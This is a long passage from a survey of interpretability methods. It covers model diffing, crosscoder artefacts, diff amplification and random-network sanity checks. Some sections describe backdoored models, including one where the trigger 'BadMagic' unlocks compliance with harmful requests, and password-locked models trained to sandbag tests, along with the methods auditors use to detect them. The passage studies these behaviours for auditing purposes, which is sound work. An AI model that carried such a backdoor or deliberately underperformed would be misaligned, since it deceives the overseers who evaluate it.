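Comparing logits works better than comparing activations when the fine-tuning data is mixed with ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the reference model's logits from the fine-tuned model's at each position of some generic text, records the tokens whose logits rose most, and counts how often each token is recorded. This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text.

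They also split the differences for one test model into groups of tokens that rise together. The model had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code, and two of the groups matched these topics. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the made-up training documents had headings in capitals. This group reflected a real effect of training, but the effect came from the documents' layout rather than the false facts. A reference trained on true documents with the same layout should have cancelled it.

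### A control with the same recipe

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained controls of this kind to test methods for finding backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They know of no earlier test of model diffing against such controls.

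One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests if the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". When the model's weights were compared with the base model's and the main changes were translated into tokens, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by learning a small correction to each weight matrix, these words ranked just as high for the control, which always refuses harmful requests. When all the weights were trained, they ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model than for the control. An auditor who saw only the backdoored model's result could reasonably take it as a sign that something had tampered with the model's refusals.

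The controls exposed a second false detection. A method that looks for words the fine-tuned model has learned to react to often ranked the trigger first or second in the whole vocabulary. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, where the trigger does nothing, because both models had seen the trigger in training.

Other detections held up. One backdoored model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers with the trigger and in none without it. Several methods ranked whale words near the top for this model, even on ordinary text without the trigger, but none did so for its control.

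Controls can also undermine claims about the overall shape of a weight change. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured whether a change is spread over many directions or concentrated in a few. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the directions in the change Δ*W*, with the strongest first, its stable rank is

$$\mathrm{sr}(\Delta W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

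Altaf reports this as a share of its maximum, so a low value means a concentrated change. Training a small Qwen model to follow instructions gave 0.097, far below the 0.436 of random noise. Training the same model for the same number of tokens gave similar values on Wikipedia (0.093) and computer code (0.094). Wikipedia text with its words in scrambled order gave the lowest value, 0.042. A low value therefore doesn't by itself show that the change came from learning to be an assistant.

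Altaf then trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and trained a control on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half of them. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, so the control had learned essentially nothing about preferences. But the two models' weight changes had almost the same shape (0.053 and 0.055), and their main directions overlapped by 0.27, about as much as in two runs with the correct labels (0.28). Altaf therefore could not tell from the shape or main directions of the change whether a model had learned the preferences. However, the control shared half its labels with the first model, and the experiment used one small model that learned the preferences only modestly.

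The published base of OLMo 2 1B turned out not to be the ancestor of the published instruction-trained version. The cosine similarity between their weights was 0.00, while for an ordinary fine-tune and its base it is close to 1. Altaf found a better match among the base's mid-training checkpoints, with a similarity of 0.995. Stable rank could not show which reference was right, because it was 0.077 for the difference from the wrong base and 0.080 for the difference from the right one. Cosine similarity does separate the two, so it is worth checking before comparing weights in other ways.

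Few other studies vary the reference checkpoint. The comparison of base and chat models covers only five false facts. Petrowitsch and colleagues always subtract the base model, and use their controls to catch false alarms. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that existing comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its base fail to isolate the unusual behaviour that auditors want to find. It proposes keeping only the strongest direction of each weight change and amplifying differences between logits. Nobody seems to have reported how the findings for one realistic fine-tuned model change across all four kinds of reference.

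### One dictionary for two models

Averages and weight changes describe a fine-tune as a whole. To list the separate concepts that changed, researchers often use a crosscoder. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of concepts from the activations of two models at once. Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, has one activity level for a given text but a separate direction for each model. If *f_j* is the activity of latent *j* and *d_j* its direction, the crosscoder rebuilds the activations of the base and chat models as

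$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

where the *b* terms are constants. In the original version, training minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \tilde h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \tilde h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

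The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction. The last term, an L1 penalty, makes the crosscoder use few latents for each text, which tends to make the latents easier to interpret.

If a latent is useful for rebuilding only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore label latents by comparing the lengths of their two directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

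The result is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent chat-only if it scores above 0.9 and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. They found two ways a latent can be labelled chat-only without representing something learned during chat training.

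### Concepts that only look new

The first artefact, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are present in the base but weak. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model's activations and 0.3 in the base's, its activity is 1, and λ = 1. For the base, the crosscoder chooses a length *d* to minimise

$$(0.3 - d)^2 + d$$

For the base model, keeping the concept at its full strength (*d* = 0.3) gives a loss of 0.3, while dropping it (*d* = 0) gives 0.09, the lowest loss of any length. For the chat model, the best length is 1.5. The latent therefore scores exactly 1 and gets the label "chat-only", although the base model also had the concept. The omitted 0.3 becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

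The second artefact, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. Suppose its strength is 1 in each. One shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A chat-only latent plus a separate base-only latent adds the same amount and rebuilds the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same either way, so the crosscoder may show one concept lost and another gained when nothing changed. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

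The tie depends on how the penalty combines the two lengths. If it used their joint length, the penalty would be √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 for the shared latent and still 2 for the separate pair. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a crosscoder with the joint-length penalty produced no exclusive latents. The number of "new" concepts can therefore depend on a detail of the crosscoder's loss as well as on the two models.

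To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues take the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only latent and look for it in the base model's activations. They find the multiple β that fits best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and on its reconstruction, decoupling.

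They tried this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only, but most of them failed the test, which requires a ratio below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. They then trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of texts, about 100 per token. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. The limit on active latents also favours shared ones, because a shared latent takes one place and a separate pair takes two. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

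A latent can pass the test for being chat-specific and still have little effect on the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues therefore added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK latents by Δ_norm. For the first few tokens of an answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, they could not identify the more important latents with the same ranking.

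Both crosscoders captured about the same amount overall. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap for the first few tokens and 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part they rebuilt. A list of chat-only latents therefore leaves out much of what chat training changed.

Using the base model as the reference also accounts for some of the list. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying over the chat model's activations at these markers alone closed at least as much of the gap as using the more chat-specific half of the latents. Chat training teaches the model to use these markers, so anything it stores there will look new compared with the base model. Some of it is behaviour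 researchers want to understand, such as refusing a harmful request, and some may be only formatting. A control trained on the same chat format with different answers would help separate the two.

Even a genuine chat-only latent may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot separate concepts the model learned in chat training from old ones that became active in new situations. Stage-wise diffing, introduced in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, deals with a related problem. Researchers retrain one dictionary in steps, changing the model and the dataset separately, to tell which of the two made a concept change. This requires both checkpoints and their training data.

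The differences found also depend on the tool used to compare the models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* found many more chat-specific latents with dictionaries trained on the chat model alone, or directly on the difference between the two models' activations, than with a crosscoder.

### Finding small changes

BatchTopK solves one problem but makes a crosscoder more likely to miss the effects of a narrow fine-tune. It limits how many latents can be active, and training tends to favor latents that help reconstruct both models' activations on many texts. A narrow fine-tune may change only a small part of the activations, and only on rare texts, so representing that change does little to reduce the reconstruction error.

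Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for concepts that may differ between the models. They also add a term to the loss that requires these latents alone to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{fine-tuned}} - W^{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ f_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\Big\rVert^2$$

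Each *W* contains one model's directions, *f*_Δ contains the activations of the reserved latents, and the 0 removes the shared latents. To make the difference easier to find, both models also process answers that each of them generated for ordinary prompts.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have false beliefs, a secret word, a love of cats or a general tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, it examined the three latents with the most lopsided directions. The method succeeded if strengthening or weakening a latent changed the trained-in behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated that latent matched the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features (DSF), which forces some latents to have the same direction in both models, succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded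 on four or five.

A method built to find differences between models might find some where none exist. When Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model, the relative lengths of the directions stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is reassuring, but it is the easiest possible test because the true difference is exactly zero. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test, since the fine-tuning produces real differences but no odd behaviour. The controls in the backdoor experiments show why this harder test matters.

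They also strengthened the latents in the *base* model. It normally disagrees that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when they added the cake latent. For the harmful-advice models, Kassem and colleagues take such results to mean that the base already had the capability in dormant form. It seems safer to conclude only that the base's later layers can respond to the direction once someone adds it, because the results don't show that the base ever produces it by itself. Adding the cat latent to the base made it talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats, so fine-tuning may have turned a general direction for animals into a more specific preference.

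### Models without a common ancestor

A crosscoder can compare a new model with an old one from a different developer, even though the two have no earlier version in common. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents this as a way to look for risks that nobody has thought to test for.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. They divided the crosscoder's dictionary in advance into latents for the first model, latents for the second, and shared latents. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this method found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

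Qwen had a latent linked to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square with something like propaganda, and weakening it gave a more truthful answer. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS-20B had an unexpected latent for copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

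To test without the crosscoder whether a latent was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer the latent. They then strengthened the latent in both models and had an AI judge rate how similar the effects were. The main political latents had no similar effect in the other model. A poor map could also produce this result, so the test supports exclusivity but doesn't prove it.

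Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that most of the latents their method labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In three training runs with different random seeds, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. A latent can also be exclusive to one model when both models know about a concept but represent it differently. Llama knows about the Chinese Communist Party, but has no single direction that works as Qwen's does. Because the two models share no training history, the comparison cannot show which part of either model's training produced a difference.

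Comparing two models may not always require examining their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that compared two models' outputs did about as well as a method based on a dictionary of concepts, and usually described the differences in more general terms.

### Amplifying a rare behaviour

Some effects of fine-tuning are so rare that ordinary testing misses them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes exaggerating the difference between two checkpoints to reveal them. This amounts to contrastive decoding with the fine-tuned model as the expert and the base model as the amateur, so it extrapolates the change that training made. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the words that would reveal the behaviour are still very improbable, the text may become incoherent before the amplification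 is strong enough to produce them.

Showing that an amplified model misbehaves is not enough, because the real model may do so once in a thousand answers or never. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, work back from the amplified rate to the real one. They study fine-tuning that is meant to make a failure rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model through the base and beyond:

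$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{base}} - \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}) - \log Z_\alpha$$

The last term keeps the probabilities summing to 1. The result is the fine-tuned model at α = −1 and the base model at α = 0. The failure should become more common when α is above 0.

In the main example, a model writes code to compare two secret passwords. It fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, because the time the test takes can leak information. Two thousand samples from the base or the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures, and measuring both rates directly took several hundred thousand samples. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples were failures (12.1%).

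To get back to the real models, they assume that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as α decreases. The slope *r* comes from the same 124 failures, by calculating how quickly the probability of each would change with α. The estimated rate is then

$$P(\alpha) = P(4.5)\, e^{\,r(\alpha - 4.5)}$$

With a made-up slope of 1.8, this gives about 37 failures per million for the base model and 6 per million for the fine-tuned model. If the slope were 1.6, the fine-tuned model's rate would be 18 per million, so a small error in the slope can triple the estimate. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly.

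The same α can have different effects on two fine-tunes. If one changed every logit twice as much as the other, an α of 2 for the first would have the same effect as an α of 4 for the second. An auditor who used the same α for both could conclude that the first was more dangerous just because its training had moved it further from the base. Reichherzer and colleagues suggest measuring how far the amplified model's predictions have moved from the base's. On that scale, the failure rates of six fine-tunes of the same base model roughly followed a single curve.

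## What does comparison with a random or noise-damaged network show?

A model's earliest version, before training, has random weights. Comparing a trained model with this version is a poor way to find out what one round of fine-tuning changed, but a good way to test a method of analysis. If the method finds the same thing in both, training did not produce that result.

### Heatmaps from untrained networks

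Many attribution methods produce a heatmap of the pixels in a photograph that mattered most to the network's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested whether such heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, an image classifier, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the input. After each stage, they compared the new heatmap with the original.

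Plain slopes passed the test, because their heatmap changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. GradCAM, which highlights regions that matter to one of the network's last layers, also passed. Guided backpropagation computes slopes but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its heatmap hardly changed even when every weight was random, so it can't help find a fault in the weights.

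The result for integrated gradients was mixed. Its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues included the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero almost at once.

The black reference explains much of this. In a linear model with a black reference, each attribution is the pixel's brightness times its weight. Here are three pixels in two networks with unrelated, made-up weights:

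| Pixel brightness | Weight in network A | Attribution in A | Weight in network B | Attribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.08 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The two networks rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders if we include the signs of the attributions, but both rank them by brightness if we ignore the signs. A heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution will therefore look like the photograph, whatever the weights are.

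A network's design can also produce a convincing heatmap without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter across an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Each pixel's slope depends only on which of the nearby results are positive. In a uniform area, that pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same slope. The pattern changes at an edge, so the heatmap traces edges even if the filter is random.

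In a second test, networks were trained on pictures with shuffled labels until they predicted more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and does no better than chance on new ones. Its integrated gradients heatmap for a handwritten zero still clearly showed the zero, so an analyst could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

### When the heatmaps should match

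A trained network's heatmap can also match a random network's and still be accurate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example using images of handwritten digits with noise scattered across them, where the brightness of the noise reveals the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, but its expected gradients heatmap looked just like that of a random network. The trained network could get its answer from noise all over the image, so a heatmap spread just as widely may well be accurate.

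This dataset was built specially for the article. Researchers would normally run the test on unaltered pictures, but nobody knows what an accurate heatmap looks like for those either, so nobody knows how different the two heatmaps should be.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. It used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting whichever object determined the label and giving a visibly different heatmap for a random network. A photograph of a single bird, however, may contain little else to highlight. Comparing two trained networks is more informative than comparing a trained one with a random one, because it shows whether the heatmap follows what each network learned to do.

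Passing the test is weak evidence. Suppose a method used the weights only to seed a random number generator and highlighted pixels at random. It would pass without explaining anything, because its heatmap would change completely whenever the weights changed.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Probes have a similar problem. A high score could mean that the model's activations contain the property, or that the probe learned the task from its labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test that keeps the model the same and changes the labels.

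Suppose the probe's task is to label each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the text accordingly. "Walk" might become an adverb wherever it appears, and "the" a verb. The model can't have learned these tags in its own training, so the probe has to learn them. Then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real task} - \text{accuracy on control task}$$

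The following numbers are made up. They assume that every word in the test text also occurs in the probe's training text, and that 90% of the words in the test text have their most common tag:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises one tag per word | 90% | 100% | −10 points |
| Large neural network | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| Linear classifier | 95% | 60% | 35 points |

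The memorising probe gets 90% of the real tags right just by recognising each word, without using any grammatical information in the activations. The large network is the most accurate, but it learns random tags nearly as well, so it could be memorising too. The linear classifier is slightly less accurate but provides much better evidence that the activations contain grammatical information.

Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern in real probes for this task. Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a neural-network probe, often did not make it more selective.

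Each word has to keep the same random tag. If "walk" got a new one each time it appeared, the probe could learn nothing that carried over to new text. Every probe would score at chance on the control task, and even the memorising probe would look highly selective. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes low selectivity to mean that researchers can't tell what the probe used. Low selectivity doesn't prove that the property is absent from the activations.

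*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the use of random tags as a control. Its method prompts the language model for the tag instead of training a separate classifier on the activations. It scored about 94% on the real tags and 74.48% on the random ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper attributes this result to the control task's faulty assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. Each random tag depends on the word's identity, which the activations usually contain. A good score on the control task may therefore come partly from information in the model's activations.

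Researchers can also design the control to check for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position.

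The control shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. This preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the activations and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so they must have detected something besides position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was 0.28 for the probes trained on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for those trained on Qwen 2.5 7B.

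### Readable features without training

Like a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of latents, but from a single model's activations. Researchers often judge the dictionary automatically. A language model writes an explanation of each latent from texts that activate it, and then the same or another model uses the explanation to predict where else the latent is active. If the predictions are accurate, the latent counts as interpretable.

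Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, in five versions:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
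| Re-randomised, real embeddings | All weights except the token embeddings and the final scoring step |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Noise control | Only the embeddings, with new random numbers each time a token appears |

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text for layers throughout each network, then tested 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores of the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the random networks about as well as those of the trained one. These results held when they changed the dictionary size and when they used ten times as much training text.

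The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random networks scored lower. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found clear differences between trained and random networks, one in single-layer transformers and the other in models trained on chess games. So the failure doesn't affect every model or every kind of data.

Some latents in a random network detect a single token. One from layer 28 responded to "lat", whether in "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname "Dovlatov". Another responded to "tasks". Such latents are easy to explain, and it is easy to predict where they will be active. A random network can have them because each token always enters with the same embedding, and random layers don't erase the differences between tokens.

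Heap and colleagues describe the general idea with a simple model. Suppose an activation *x* is a combination of a few active features *z*, each with its own direction in the matrix *D*. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives

$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find them. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that random networks can also make activations sparser than the networks' inputs. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

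The entropy of each latent's activity over tokens distinguished the trained networks from the random ones. Entropy is higher when the activity is spread over more tokens. The "lat" latent, which is active on only one token, has an entropy of 0, while a latent that responded equally to the names of the seven days of the week, and to nothing else, would have an entropy of ln 7, or about 1.95. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random networks.

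High entropy alone doesn't distinguish the trained network from the noise control, because latents in both had it. The control's latents responded to many unrelated tokens and had poor explanations. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and also had accurate explanations.

Arguably, the autoencoder described the random network correctly, since that network does keep tokens apart. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. But their result means that a high average score is not evidence that the latents represent learned concepts.

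The choice of random reference also matters. The step-0 networks differed more from the trained ones than the re-randomised networks did, especially in how strongly the latents were active. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. If they had used only step 0, they might have mistaken the effect of weight size for something the network had learned. Size-matched controls guard against the same error in ablation.

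### When noise raises the score

Adding a little noise to a network's weights normally makes it worse. In 2024, Tice and colleagues used the exceptions to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that hides an ability has to have both the ability and something that suppresses it. If noise disrupts the suppression first, the score goes up. Their measure is the improvement ratio:

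$$\xi = \frac{\max_\sigma\, \text{accuracy with noise of strength } \sigma}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

Taylor, Black and colleagues tested the idea in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a project led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers can use the password to measure the hidden ability. On a set of hacking challenges, for example, Cedar scored 31% without the password and 58% with it, so recovering all of the ability would give a ratio of about 1.9.

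After the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues added noise to the weights. The average ratio was 1.094 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tests where they performed normally. This difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the ratios varied too much from test to test to identify a sandbagger reliably. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 in the most favourable cases.

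Noise worked much better on models that were only instructed to underperform than on models trained to do so, typically doubling the instructed models' scores. Noise may disrupt instruction-following more easily than a habit trained into the weights. Tests on instructed models could therefore make the method look more reliable than it is for trained ones.

Some of the rise on normal tests may come from picking the best result across noise levels. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the researcher tries five noise levels. The model's true accuracy is 50% at every level, but the best of the five results will average about 56%, which gives a ratio of about 1.12 without any hidden ability. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the noise level on one set of questions and measure the ratio on another.

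If a rise in score holds up on new questions, the model must already have had some ability it wasn't showing, because random noise can't teach it anything about the task. But the rise doesn't show why the ability was hidden. The model might have been refusing to answer, using the wrong format or choosing one option too often, and noise could reduce any of these. Taylor and colleagues found that noise raised Cedar's scores even when the prompt contained the password and there was no sandbagging left to remove, though the rise was often slightly smaller. Testing with the password is a good control, but a real auditor wouldn't have it.

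### When noise changes nothing

If noise doesn't raise the score, the model may still have a hidden ability. Suppose a model could answer 80% of a set of four-option questions, but training has lowered its score to 25%, the level of guessing. If moderate noise removes the suppression in half of its answers and lowers its underlying ability only to 70%, the score rises to 47.5%. But if only stronger noise removes the suppression, and that noise also destroys the ability, the score stays at 25% at every noise level, as it would for a model without the ability.

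*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports failures of this kind in four altered versions of the language model Mistral. Two needed a password, and two had gone through "circuit breaking", a kind of training that disrupts a model's activations when it starts to produce unwanted content. The table compares their accuracy under weight noise with their accuracy when the prompt contained five worked examples:

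| Model | Weight noise | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 15.62% | 57.84% |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 15.51% | 51.35% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 0.00% | 26.76% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 0.11% | 28.11% |

Roger (2025), in *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, tried using noise to collect better answers for fine-tuning. Each round sampled 640 answers and kept 64 for training. Roger then tested the resulting model without noise on 100 problems and called the method "surprisingly ineffective", though he suspects that better algorithms could do much more.

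Fine-tuning on the task was far more effective in the auditing game. After training on a single correct demonstration, Cedar's score on the hacking challenges rose from 31% to 59%, and Oak's from 28% to 64%. However, a demonstration contains information about the task, unlike noise. One of the honest models went from 28% to 98% at noughts and crosses after the same kind of training. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.
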